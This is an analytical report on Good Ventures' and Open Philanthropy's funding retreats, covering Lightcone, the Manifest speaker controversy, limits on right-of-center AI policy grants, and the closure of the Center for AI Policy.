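Moskovitz explained that he withdrew that agreement because of how he had read the word "or" in Habryka's guess. He had taken the part about weirdness to cover more than reputation, and had been pleased to see it included. Habryka replied that he, too, had never meant only public relations. Moskovitz did not withdraw his concern about digital minds, and later explained that he had raised it to show that his reasons were not all selfish.

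Reputation therefore remains part of the explanation, but the retraction is evidence that it is not all of it. Another participant thought Moskovitz did not want to keep funding things he did not endorse. Moskovitz answered that this described some of the decision but not all of it. A LessWrong commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* suggested that he cared less about reputation itself than about what a good one provides, such as political influence and freedom from having to defend himself. If so, the official reason and the reputational one overlap, because answering critics of a strange grant takes up a donor's time.

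One objection to the reputational reading is that most of the recent bad press concerned work that Good Ventures kept funding. The participant who raised it listed AI risk, FTX and billionaire philanthropy as the usual subjects, and could think of only one possible exception, Wytham Abbey. An EA charity had bought this manor house near Oxford as a conference venue with Open Philanthropy's support.

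Moskovitz did not dispute the pattern, but others argued that past coverage is a poor guide to future coverage. One participant reported that even highly educated friends outside the movement found spending on the welfare of AI minds very strange, and could easily imagine an article about rich people in Silicon Valley worrying about robots while millions of real people suffered. Another, who worked on animal welfare, said that wild animals and invertebrates had not caused a scandal either, but that people saw them as a risk. The objection shows that Good Ventures was not simply leaving whatever the newspapers had attacked, but it doesn't show that Moskovitz was unconcerned about what they might attack next.

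Most of the areas were small, unusual and of doubtful value to Moskovitz, so a donor would drop them whether he lacked time or feared ridicule. Lightcone is a better test of the motive because Moskovitz said that AI safety deserved more of his attention, and Lightcone runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many AI safety researchers publish.

Open Philanthropy also had evidence that LessWrong was good value. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked people doing promising work in its priority areas what had helped them, weighted the answers by the expected impact of each person's work, and compared the results with each project's cost. According to *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, LessWrong cost $46 per point of impact, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism together with the EA Forum. Habryka chose these figures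 for a fundraising appeal, and the survey was only one of many things Open Philanthropy considered. The figures still make it unlikely that staff turned against LessWrong because it performed badly.

Lack of time explains why Moskovitz would not examine each such grant himself. He would not leave the grants to the staff either, because he distrusted their judgement, still felt responsible for the grantees and disliked being associated with them.

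Good Ventures may not account for every change at Open Philanthropy. One LessWrong commenter read about four years of its grants and thought that nearly all the useful ones on superintelligence came from before its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, left. Habryka also believed that Open Philanthropy had made serious mistakes of its own. Both were giving their own opinions of the grants' quality, but a change of leadership could have cost some grantees their funding even if the donor had been less cautious.

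### The Manifest dispute

Moskovitz's dislike of the association had a lot to do with decoupling, the rationalist habit of judging an idea apart from whoever holds it. He wrote in the Good Ventures thread that this had turned into "a kind of purity test". He thought the community welcomed people with the most extreme opinions as long as they had at least one that was both true and unpopular. Habryka called this a poor description. He said rationalists would listen to such a person on one topic without giving them lasting respect, which they granted very selectively.

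Moskovitz also complained that rationalists made room for such people in "guest" spaces, and referred to a "frankly stark example" on the EA Forum the week before. He did not identify the post, but at least one reader thought he might have meant the argument over Manifest, a prediction-market festival held that June at Lighthaven, Lightcone's venue in Berkeley.

The dispute concerned a handful of the 57 speakers on the festival's website, above all Richard Hanania, a right-wing writer known for provocative remarks about race. In *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, an attendee wrote that they had enjoyed the event and found people extremely friendly, but objected that the organisers had chosen several very controversial speakers, who then drew others. The *Guardian* also reported on links between the festival and people it described as racists and eugenicists. In *Sam Bankman-Fried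 funded a group with racist ties*, an EA Forum discussion of that report, readers complained that the journalists had got basic facts wrong. One was frustrated that the errors had drawn attention away from the allegations about speakers and attendees, which nobody had challenged.

In *Why so many racists at Manifest* (2024), Austin Chen took responsibility for inviting about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests. He had looked for notable people who had something interesting to say and whom the audience would enjoy. Chen wrote that he found some of Hanania's tweets distasteful but valued his support for prediction markets, which included running a forecasting competition with Manifold, Chen's prediction market company. A couple of months before the festival, the organisers had worried that they were inviting too many controversial people, and Chen had tried to balance them with guests who were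 "warm, kind and gracious".

This did not satisfy a professional forecaster who ran an AI think tank and would otherwise have been an obvious guest. He stayed away to avoid being associated with Hanania. One of Hanania's defenders answered that Hanania challenged his right-leaning readers on subjects such as animal suffering, and that others should be free to argue with him in person. The two sides also disagreed about what Hanania had meant by one notorious tweet. Critics read it as calling black people animals, while Hanania said he meant criminals and those who excuse them.

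Accounts differ on who paid for Manifest. One participant in the Good Ventures thread believed that most of the money had come from Open Philanthropy. A Manifold team member later wrote that Manifold, its charitable sister organisation Manifund, and Manifest had never received Open Philanthropy funding, and speculated that the choice of speakers had come to seem too great a reputational risk. The denial is more credible because the team would know its own finances. Manifold's EA funding came from other sources. About $1 million of its $2.9 million in investment, for example, originated with the FTX Future Fund.

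Habryka has said that grants from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund covered most of about $3 million in renovation costs at Lighthaven. Manifest rented the space, and in the discussion of the *Guardian* report he said that Lightcone had made money on the event even after paying its staff. He added that renting to a group did not mean endorsing it, and that he would also rent to AI company teams whose work he condemned far more strongly. Open Philanthropy's money therefore helped renovate the venue but did not pay for the speakers. Moskovitz might reasonably have felt that this was still too close, because he feared discovering that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed.

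Manifest cannot have caused Good Ventures to start withdrawing from Lightcone, because the withdrawal began the year before, but it may have strengthened Moskovitz's view of the rationalists. A commenter on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* thought that Moskovitz objected to racism rather than bad publicity, and had conferences like Manifest in mind. Moskovitz himself gave several reasons without ranking them.

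### What happened to the grantees

Lightcone's grants show that the withdrawal happened in stages. Open Philanthropy once recommended $4.5 million over two years for Lightcone's general support (*Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*). Its next award to Lightcone was $2.96 million over two years (*Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023*). Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. By late 2024, Good Ventures would not accept recommendations to fund LessWrong either.

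Lightcone cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million. Good Ventures caused only part of this, since FTX had been another of Lightcone's three big funders. Lightcone had to return about half of its FTX Future Fund money and spent a further 15 per cent on legal fees. Jaan Tallinn helped provide $1.7 million for the settlement as an advance, so he would withhold half of any future grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders awarded to Lightcone, up to a total of $1.29 million. About half of those recommenders could not vote on Lightcone because they were friends with its staff.

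Individual donors replaced some of the money. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each in 2023, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Lighthaven earned about $1.8 million in 2024, against costs of $2.6 million. But Lightcone had only about $200,000 in the bank late that year, when it was asking for $3 million to cover the next twelve months. It now has to ask the public for money that three institutions used to provide, and its later appeal, for 2026, shows $1.46 million raised towards a goal of $2 million.

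The cuts also weakened an attempt to find other donors. Lightcone had built software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others had used to distribute more than $100 million, and it was developing Lightspeed Grants, a service meant to attract more funders. Habryka said in the Good Ventures thread that he had stopped working on Lightspeed in large part because Open Philanthropy had ended its support for everything except LessWrong. Another participant replied that Tallinn was the natural funder for such projects, since they mainly helped him give his money away. Habryka granted that Open Philanthropy's choice was "not a crazy decision". Moskovitz, who also wanted more donors, said he regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility.

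The Navigation Fund, another foundation, promised to sustain Rethink Priorities' work on insects through 2026, but the group's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities also believed that Good Ventures' withdrawal had cost it significant funding for research on digital minds, though it called this speculative. It had found some replacement funding for that research, but no long-term commitment.

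Nobody has published how many grantees found new support. Luke Muehlhauser wrote after the November 2024 election that over the previous year Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. He acknowledged that these donors turned down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Habryka suspected that most grants Good Ventures would not make went unfunded, but said he would not be very surprised if 60 per cent of them found a donor.

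The speed of the exit made it harder for grantees to replace the lost funding. One commenter compared the exit to a mass layoff, for which American employers must give more notice because many people will be looking for similar jobs at once. When a dominant funder leaves a field, its grantees likewise all approach the same few remaining donors. The commenter thought such a funder owed its grantees patience, especially if it was leaving for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

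On 1 October 2025, about sixteen months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again willing to support work on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as macrostrategy. Open Philanthropy did not explain the change. It doubted the change would make a huge difference in practice, because by then it could send promising projects to other donors. It did not mention invertebrates, wild animals or the rationalist community.

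## Limits on funding for right-of-center AI policy work

Open Philanthropy's October 2025 update mentioned only one openly political area, right-of-center AI policy. By then people had been arguing for almost a year about how much of this work Good Ventures refused to fund.

### How the claim narrowed

*Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (Tremlett, 2024), posted on the EA Forum on 4 November 2024, asked grantees to report what they had lost. Two days later, Manifest organiser Austin Chen replied by reposting a comment of Habryka's. As far as Habryka could tell from what he had heard, Open Philanthropy refused to support policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He attributed this to Moskovitz, who he said was very active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be linked to anything "right-coded". Habryka thought an AI policy group that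 wanted to work with conservatives might therefore lose all its funding, and he expected groups to avoid conservatives as a result. He warned that he was speculating about people with reasons to hide their motives, but he was quite confident of the broad trends.

Zachary Robinson, another forum user, replied "This is false" on 7 November, without giving an example or a source. Chen asked for examples the same day, and someone offered Civita, a Norwegian think tank that discusses aid policy with the country's conservative lawmakers. Habryka answered on 8 November that Norway was irrelevant because he was talking about American party politics. He said that several people at or close to Open Philanthropy had told him it was very hesitant about anything right-coded, and that he resented a bare denial "from high up". He also drafted an answer that he thought Robinson could honestly have given,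 which said that Open Philanthropy had become much more hesitant to fund right-leaning political groups, but that it was too strong to say it would fund none.

Part of the disagreement came from confusing Open Philanthropy, the adviser, with Moskovitz, the donor. Habryka's claim was about Open Philanthropy, but he had also written that many of its staff would love to fund more organisations on the right and that Moskovitz's constraints mostly prevented them. Someone who knew the staff could therefore sincerely call the claim false, even though a conservative group that needed Good Ventures' money would have found it roughly true.

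In a post on 14 November, Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, called AI policy work that engages conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected" and said that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-center opportunities "to several funders". A reader named Jason asked whether it was significant that this sentence did not mention Good Ventures. On 19 November Muehlhauser confirmed that it was, saying that Good Ventures had indicated "some time ago" that it did not think it was the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He added that this was pretty far from Habryka's version and that the boundaries might shift. Habryka was glad to have the answer but thought the original post had done substantial harm, because most readers would have taken it to mean that Good Ventures had no real objection to such grants.

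In October 2025, Good Ventures agreed to consider "a wider range" of grants for right-of-center AI policy work case by case. Open Philanthropy hoped to develop clearer criteria over time.

By November 2024, the largest donor to AI safety had told its adviser that it did not want to fund some right-of-center advocacy. Muehlhauser was in a position to know, and he had no obvious reason to invent a restriction that embarrassed his main client. The later promise of "a wider range" also implies that the range had been narrower. Habryka was right that a limit existed, but he was wrong, or at least careless, about its extent.

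It is unclear from the two statements which kinds of advocacy were excluded, or whether the test was a group's politics, its audience or the policies it wanted. Muehlhauser used the word "advocacy", so research by a conservative think tank may have remained acceptable. "Some time ago" could mean before or after the June 2024 withdrawal.

The motive is uncertain too. Habryka's explanation is plausible, and he said Moskovitz had made "relatively concrete" statements to this effect, but he did not quote one in the exchange with Robinson. Muehlhauser did not mention the Democratic Party. A donor might think he is the wrong funder because he dislikes a group's ideas, because his friends in politics would object, or because his name would hurt the group among Republicans. In the same post, Muehlhauser wrote that some organisations have more impact with money from other funders, and that some prefer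 funders without Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies and particular grantees.

The argument continued into February 2026, when Richard Ngo, another forum user, complained that six people had marked Robinson's denial as "helpful". Chen, one of the six, said he had wanted to thank an organisation's leader for saying anything at all, and that he still wished someone would elaborate.

### What the grants show

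The best evidence against Habryka's original wording is a grant that nobody mentioned in his exchange with Robinson. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $552,500 for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation* gives the purpose as policy research and advocacy to improve AI safety. Good Ventures also lists the grant on its website, so it evidently paid for AI advocacy by a group on the right.

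Open Philanthropy then stopped funding the Foundation for American Innovation. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) records a second award of $423,500 in July 2024, the month after the withdrawal announcement. Open Philanthropy called this an "exit grant", the term it had also used for its last payment to Lightcone, and said the money was for operational support. The two awards total $976,000, more than a token sum for the field. For comparison, Open Philanthropy recommended $636,000 over two years for AI governance work at the Tony Blair Institute, and $3 million over two years for the Center for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that does AI policy research and education.

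FAI's history contradicts the claim that Open Philanthropy would fund nothing right of center, but it is also the clearest sign of the narrower limit. The timing of Open Philanthropy's exit fits Muehlhauser's account well, but neither organisation gave a reason for it, and funders leave grantees for many reasons, including disappointment with the work.

When Habryka first made his claim on LessWrong, a commenter raised another counterexample, the Horizon fellowship programme, which deliberately places fellows in both Democratic and Republican congressional offices. Habryka accepted this and said that Open Philanthropy did fund explicitly bipartisan groups. But he predicted that Horizon's funding would be in danger if a former fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly credited the programme, and that it would not be if the fellow were a prominent Democrat. He gave no example of this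 happening.

Muehlhauser also cited Horizon as proof that Good Ventures pays for work that engages the right, and expected its grantees to do more of this once Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. Another LessWrong commenter, who had no objection to funders playing politics, suggested asking what share of any "bipartisan" initiative's staff were Republicans, and considered many of the bipartisan projects that Open Philanthropy supported to be quite left-leaning. Muehlhauser acknowledged that most people in AI governance were personally left of center and had more contacts on that side, whoever funded them. Horizon is good evidence that Good Ventures would pay for contact with Republicans, but little evidence of whether it would fund a group that calls itself conservative.

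Older grants outside AI went further. An EA Forum commenter listed three to the Niskanen Center for work on immigration. People from the libertarian Cato Institute founded Niskanen, though the commenter considered it centrist by then. The commenter also cited Open Philanthropy's 2021 criminal justice reform grant to the Nolan Center for Justice at the American Conservative Union, which runs the annual conservative conference CPAC. Most of the groups Open Philanthropy supported in its criminal justice work seemed to the commenter to lean left.

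The American Conservative Union is much more than "slightly" right of center, so the grant shows that Open Philanthropy was once willing to be linked with committed conservatives when both wanted the same reform. The grant is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy was still willing in 2024, because Habryka believed Moskovitz had grown more worried about reputation since then.

On 8 November 2024, as a quick test of more recent grants, Habryka gave OpenAI's model o1-preview a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's grants since January and asked whether any went to a right-of-center political think tank or organisation in the United States. The model found none. Jeff Kaufman, another forum user, suspected that it hadn't classified the grants as political and suggested asking the same question about left-of-center groups. Habryka did so on 14 November, and the model picked out 11 of 151 grants, worth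 $6.4 million out of about $162 million.

Those 11 grants included two to housing groups that want cities to allow more building, two to the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and several for farm animals or plant-based food that made up nearly half of the money. One paid for advocacy on Korean foreign aid and another for economic reform in India, although Habryka had asked about work in the United States. None was for AI policy. Kaufman thought the housing movement was neither left nor right, and that global health and animal welfare were outside the argument. He thought only the Clinton grants and one to Albright Stonebridge, a firm co-founded by a Democratic secretary of state, were reasonable guesses.

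The result depends heavily on which grants are counted. If left and right grants were equally likely, the chance that all 11 would fall on the left would be 1 in 2,048. For only the three that Kaufman accepted, it would be 1 in 8, which could easily be luck. Equal odds are also the wrong benchmark if most applicants lean left.

The model also did not report FAI's exit grant. Either it missed the grant or Open Philanthropy had not yet added it to the list, and both possibilities weaken the test. Habryka called the model's second answer not great and wanted someone to look more closely at the AI grants. His test is consistent with a limit on right-of-center work, but it adds very little to Muehlhauser's confirmation.

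Public evidence that Good Ventures has funded a conservative AI policy group since October 2025 is hard to find. The announcement named no grantee. Such groups did receive some money from other sources. Longterm Wiki, an online database of grants, lists $189,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to FAI in July 2023 and a 2025 grant of Jaan Tallinn's money with FAI as the "receiving charity". That label may mean that FAI only hosted the project, but the grant suggests that another donor could still support work at FAI after Good Ventures had left. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that a political network with $40 million from Anthropic supported Republican candidates in the 2026 elections through a group called Defending Our Values.

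### Money or proposals

Muehlhauser did not think Good Ventures' limit should change what people did. His team had searched for right-of-center policy opportunities for years and had found only a few that met its standard for reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Other donors had "millions (maybe tens of millions)" available for such work. He argued that good proposals were scarcer than money, and that anyone who wanted to start or expand a right-of-center group should do so and apply for funding.

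Habryka disagreed on several points. He noted that the other donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy sent them, so a refusal by Good Ventures still meant much less money and gave founders a strong reason to avoid working with the right. He also thought Muehlhauser had not met most of the people who could do good work in the area, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Habryka knew of one or two projects that had eventually found money, and he had the impression that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slightly hurt them. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had thought those projects weak even though their politics counted in their favour, and he asked Habryka to send him better candidates.

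They also disagreed about Good Ventures' share of the funding. Habryka estimated that it supplied at least 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied that this "isn't true", and specifically not for his AI governance and policy team. Habryka offered to bet that the share for 2024 was above 90 per cent, counting only grants that Open Philanthropy's advice had caused. Muehlhauser pointed to a jointly funded project and left the discussion.

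Habryka estimated that other donors put about $20 million a year into that project. He credited Open Philanthropy with half of this, $10 million, for persuading them, and compared it with the roughly $600 million a year from Good Ventures. On these figures, it would take about three such projects a year to bring the other donors' share above 5 per cent.

Open Philanthropy says other donors supplied about 15 per cent of the money it had raised or directed by 2024, which would put Good Ventures' share at 85 per cent, not the 95 per cent Habryka estimated. If Good Ventures gave $600 million, the other donors gave about $106 million. Crediting Open Philanthropy with half of that, as Habryka did for the joint project, raises Good Ventures' share to 92 per cent. Habryka would have won his bet, though his estimate would have been a little high.

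Neither percentage is very informative about conservative AI groups. Habryka conceded that Good Ventures' share might be substantially lower in AI policy, a field he knew less about. And if Good Ventures will not fund a certain kind of advocacy, its share of that advocacy's funding is zero, however large its share of other funding. A founder needs to know whether the remaining donors will fund the group.

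Suppose that eight people in the United States could each start a right-of-center AI policy group good enough to fund, at $1 million a year. If Good Ventures is willing, all eight apply and get the money. If it isn't, Open Philanthropy shows each proposal to four other donors, who have $10 million between them and decide independently. Some founders hear that the largest donor dislikes such work and never apply. Let *d* be the share of founders who stay away and *r* the chance that any one donor refuses. The expected number of groups with funding is then:

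8 × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *r*⁴)

| Chance that each donor refuses | Chance that at least one accepts | Groups funded if 10% of founders stay away | Groups funded if 60% stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 59% | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 19% | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The middle row suggests that both men could be right about refusals. Each donor turns down four proposals in five, yet 59 per cent of the proposals get funded, close to the 60 per cent that Habryka said would not surprise him. Muehlhauser similarly wrote that the other funders declined most recommendations but the grantees often ended up with funding. The 59 per cent figure depends on the donors having different tastes. If all four share the same doubts, they act like a single donor, and only 20 per cent of the proposals get funded.

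The money doesn't run out in any of these cases, and even the best one uses only $6.8 million of the $10 million. An adviser would always see more money than good proposals and could honestly report that proposals were the bottleneck. With a 50 per cent refusal rate and 60 per cent of founders staying away, only three of the eight groups get funding, and nearly all of the loss comes from people who never applied. We therefore can't tell from Muehlhauser's observation that money was left over whether capable conservatives were rare or had been put off.

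His better evidence is that the search had gone on "for years". If good proposals were already scarce before Good Ventures set its limit, the limit cannot have caused the whole shortage. Habryka answered that Open Philanthropy had been looking among the wrong people all along, which is possible, but he did not name anyone it had overlooked. Nobody in the exchange said how many founders had stayed away.

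A funder can also help start organisations when founders are lacking. Coefficient Giving now considers this part of its staff's job. It approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after their first conversation. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is an open call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. Even if Muehlhauser was right that few good right-of-center proposals existed in 2024, his employer could have tried to encourage more, as it has since done in other areas.

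Other donors also matter more than they did then. In November 2024, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a 43 per cent chance that by 2026 effective altruism would have another donor as large as Good Ventures was in 2020. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away so far, and that the organisation is likely to be one of two main channels for new giving by people who have grown rich from AI. If that money arrives and the new donors are less worried about conservative grantees, Good Ventures' limit will matter much less to a founder on the right.

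### Refusing and saying so

Hardly anyone in these exchanges argued that Moskovitz and Tuna had a duty to fund conservatives. Jason, who had noticed the gap in Muehlhauser's post, explicitly declined to criticise Good Ventures for its limit, because he thought it generally wrong to blame donors for turning down work that conflicts with their values. A LessWrong commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* tentatively read Moskovitz as feeling morally responsible for what his money did and not trusting that good grants would balance out bad ones. A donor who feels this way about funding a political movement has an ordinary reason not to fund its advocates.

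David Mathers, an EA Forum user, had no problem with Good Ventures refusing right-wing projects whose ideas it sincerely considered bad. He thought it would be "a lot dodgier" if Moskovitz had no objection to a project himself and refused it only to keep his influence among Democrats. Mathers suspected something like this was happening, because he doubted that applicants for AI policy grants wanted money to promote racism or keep women out of work.

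I find his distinction useful but too neat.

Open Philanthropy's own AI policy team saw a need for right-of-center work, which Muehlhauser called urgent and neglected. A donor could take the opposite view and turn down conservative groups to keep influence among Democrats, if Democrats are the people most likely to pass an AI safety law. One commenter on the podcast argued for concentrating on the Democratic Party before the 2024 election for this reason, believing that Donald Trump would do whatever the AI industry paid him to do.

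Jason complained that secrecy leaves people guessing whether the "800-pound gorilla" of the field will fund their work. Small donors need to know too, because they can't fill a funding gap they don't know about. Cari Tuna's account of Open Philanthropy supports telling them. She told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that Open Philanthropy's research and recommendations were always meant for other donors as well as Good Ventures. Those donors could use the research better if they knew which good proposals Good Ventures was likely to refuse.

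Habryka believed that Open Philanthropy said so little about its limits because stating them at all would make people annoyed with Moskovitz. A published rule against conservative advocacy could also hurt grantees that had nothing to do with the rule. For example, a Republican office might hesitate to accept a Horizon fellow if the programme's best-known funder had announced that it would not support the Republican side.

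Good Ventures could avoid some of that damage by describing the activities it will not fund, without explaining its reasons or naming a party. It could also tell applicants privately, early enough for them to look elsewhere. These steps would not satisfy critics who want to debate the decision itself, but they would help founders who only want to know where to apply. Muehlhauser partly did this on 19 November, when he told conservatives that Good Ventures might refuse them and that other donors had money. But he did so in a comment, five days after his original post, and only because a reader had noticed that the post left this out.

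## How much direct advocacy was funded, and why not more

Groups that courted both parties also struggled to pay for lobbyists. Their leaders mostly blamed what they saw as large funders' general preference for research over advocacy, rather than Good Ventures' limits on conservative grantees. The estimates behind this complaint are rough, and the two best-known staff ratios probably come from the same count.

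### The money

A former researcher at the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington lobbying group that closed in 2025, estimated that about $20 million a year was spent on direct advocacy. The researcher found that less than 2 per cent of the money in AI safety funders' published grants went to direct advocacy. Because funders leave some grants off their public lists, and a few warn that they might omit grants for political advocacy, the researcher allowed for a true share of 1 to 15 per cent. The best guess of 2.5 per cent came from an unnamed person familiar with AI safety funding. Multiplying that share by a guess of $800 million for all AI safety spending gives the $20 million estimate.

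The total was as uncertain as the share, since the researcher thought it could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion. The lowest share of the lowest total is $4 million, and the highest share of the highest total is $300 million. The survey of grant databases found only $111.2 million of AI safety funding for 2024, so it must have counted far less than the researcher did. 2.5 per cent of that smaller total would be $2.8 million, less than a single lobbying group received from one fund that year.

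Lobbying disclosures are more reliable but cover less, since they leave out most spending on press work and public events. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. A 2026 appeal to donors called it the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4) and compared that sum with the more than $100 million that large technology companies spent. The appeal's ranking overlooks Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which has spent $2.81 million since April 2024, according to Legis1, a political data service. The industry still spent far more. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) puts all AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million.

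The estimate of $20 million a year is also out of date. In July 2026 the advocacy group Public First Action announced a $15 million campaign to win Republicans over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). By October, AI safety PACs had become "a major funding force" in the midterm elections (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). But other AI safety funding grew quickly too. The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Advocacy clearly has more money than it did, but its share of AI safety funding may not have grown.

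### The staff

CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, counted people instead of dollars. He used the websites of US groups working on AI governance, and to some extent LinkedIn, to sort their staff by job title. He classed a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a communications director as an advocate, and divided managers and support staff according to what the rest of the organisation did. This gave 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to one, which he usually rounds down to three. The same ratio in a 2026 essay appears to come from his count, so it is not independent evidence.

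Green-Lowe left out several groups, and putting them back changes the ratio only modestly.

| Who is counted | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's own count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Plus CAIP's 10 staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Plus 22 staff at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, as researchers | 224.5 | 65.75 | 3.4 |
| Plus 64 researchers at three British groups | 288.5 | 65.75 | 4.4 |

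He also tried giving researchers some credit for advocacy, assuming that they spent a tenth of their time on it and were half as effective per hour as professionals. This brought the ratio to just under three.

The sorting is harder to check because Green-Lowe kept his list of names semi-private. Some groups dislike being identified with AI safety, though he offered to show the list to people with a good reason to ask. A think tank researcher who spends half the week with Senate staff would count entirely as a researcher. Green-Lowe was also trying to save a lobbying group when he made the count, and the former CAIP researcher, who thought five to one was more realistic, had a similar stake.

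*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a separate count covering 49 non-technical organisations, but it can't be used to determine the ratio because it puts policy, governance and advocacy in one category. A reader whose institute was listed with 25 staff thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant topics.

The money and staff estimates are compatible. CAIP's budget was about $160,000 per employee. At that rate, 55.75 advocates would cost about $9 million a year, which is less than half of $20 million but well within the range. Advocates made up more than a fifth of the people Green-Lowe counted, far more than 2.5 per cent, because he left out technical research. Advocacy's tiny share of AI safety money is therefore partly a result of how much the field spends on technical work, and to that extent it is weak evidence of how funders compare lobbyists with policy analysts.

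It is not clear that three researchers per advocate is too many, but Green-Lowe argued that it was. He compared researchers to a surveyor on a building site, who is very useful to a thousand builders but would help two builders more by picking up a hammer. He thought governance research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so it is worth little when there are few advocates. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had turned into detailed legislation.

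Green-Lowe's argument works only if research has to pass through advocates to matter. Officials and AI companies also read research directly, and a single paper can serve many advocates for years. His best evidence is a neglected bill, the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. He called it uncontroversial, yet CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing it.

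### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It aimed to persuade Congress to pass laws strong enough to change AI developers' incentives. Its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small federal office block a release if an audit was inadequate. The bill also covered legal liability, large purchases of AI chips, and emergency powers over a system that was escaping human control. CAIP published it in April 2024 and revised it a year later to rely more on private auditors, which it hoped Republicans would prefer. CAIP did not ask for a ban or pause on superintelligence research because, according to Green-Lowe, doing so drew "blank stares" and quickly ended the meeting.

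In under two years, with about six full-time staff on average, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff and 20 events. It brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks, and Representative Bill Foster attended. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, one of which would have increased the powers of a safety office. None of the bills passed, but that Congress passed very little. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders can't check the best evidence that CAIP influenced legislation.

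The public evidence is thinner. Three sponsors quoted CAIP's endorsements in their press releases. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican representative whom CAIP had endorsed, later questioned the heads of AI companies in language that echoed CAIP's candidate survey. Green-Lowe also wrote that CAIP met most of the staff responsible for AI policy in both chambers about once a quarter. Congress has 535 voting members, so meeting even half of their offices that often would take more than 1,000 meetings a year. CAIP held 406 meetings in two years, so it must have met regularly with a much smaller group.

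Money was easy to raise at first. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours finding each new employee and only about one hour raising the money for a year of that person's salary. He hired as fast as he could and by January 2025 had a full team of ten, which cost $1.6 million a year.

Then CAIP's reputation among funders "quietly plummeted", as Green-Lowe put it, although the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had already rejected an application in March 2024. CAIP failed to get funding from Open Philanthropy, Longview, LTFF, Macroscopic Ventures, the crowdfunding platform Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the blogger Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang. In May 2025 it had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly a month, and by the end of June it had stopped operating.

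The former CAIP researcher began writing about the closure believing that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy. Several people who knew the funding landscape said that CAIP's own shortcomings were the main reason, and the researcher came to give these more weight. CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. One former colleague had come to doubt that Congress would pass significant legislation in the next few years and was "not excited about our team". Still, nobody the researcher consulted argued that CAIP had done more harm than good.

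### Americans for Responsible Innovation

The largest donor, Open Philanthropy, funded ARI, a group that lobbies, so CAIP's closure does not prove that the donor would not pay for lobbying. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation general support* records $3 million over two years for ARI, and its *Center for Responsible Innovation general support* records the same amount over the same period for the Center, ARI's research and education arm. Together the grants came to $3 million a year, nearly twice what CAIP needed to survive.

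The money for lobbying came through the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, itself a 501(c)(4). Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a summary of the fund's tax returns, shows $2,948,728 going to ARI in 2024, almost the whole grant. ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists Cari Tuna as the fund's president that year and Dustin Moskovitz as a director.

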